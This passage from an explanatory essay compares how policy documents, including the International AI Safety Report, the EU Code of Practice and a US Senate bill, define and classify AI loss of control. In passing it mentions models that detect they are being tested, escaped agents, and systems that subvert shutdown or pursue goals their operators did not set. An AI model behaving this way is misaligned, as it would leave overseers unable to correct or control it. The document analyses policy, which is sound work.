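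The difference is clearer in their notes for policymakers, which cover seven areas. Reliability comes up mainly under "AI agents in the economy", where the concern is that unreliable agents slow adoption. Another area covers loss of control and companies' growing use of AI to supervise AI. The priorities there include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, clear red lines for capabilities that could undermine control, and checks on the supervising AI systems. The notes call for better monitoring of systems in use in both areas, so the separation isn't complete.

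This was a way of setting research priorities, not a rejection of the report's categories. A researcher designing a test for hidden misalignment needs different methods from one measuring false answers. Casper and Mindermann had worked on the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio was on the Singapore steering committee. They still write of "misuse and malfunctions" when they describe the recent growth in incidents.

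The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act, instead classifies loss of control as a systemic risk that companies must assess and mitigate, as Stix and colleagues point out. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of academic work based on the Act's definitions, likewise has a "control" category that covers misalignment, loss of control and rogue AI. It came out before the 2025 edition of the report, so it can't be a response to it.

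These labels don't necessarily conflict with the report's, because the Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. The same escaped agent could be a systemic risk under EU law and a malfunction in the report. But a company would not find its legal duties by looking under "malfunctions".

The report's definition of loss of control may have spread further than its classification of the risk as a malfunction. Stix and colleagues quote a 2025 statement by AI experts meeting in Shanghai, which also refers to general-purpose systems that "come to operate outside of anyone's control". The 2025 Singapore Consensus, like the report's 2025 edition, includes the condition that there is no clear path to regaining control. Neither definition describes loss of control as a malfunction. Bengio worked on both the Singapore document and the report, so the similar wording may come from him or his colleagues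 rather than from readers of the report.

A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal departs furthest from the report's classification. Its definition of loss of control, as Stix and colleagues quote it, includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, works beyond its intended scope, pursues goals other than those of its designers or operators, or subverts shutdown. Read literally, the definition might cover a chatbot that ignored a request to answer in French. Under the bill, many ordinary malfunctions could count as loss of control, which the report treats as only one kind of malfunction.
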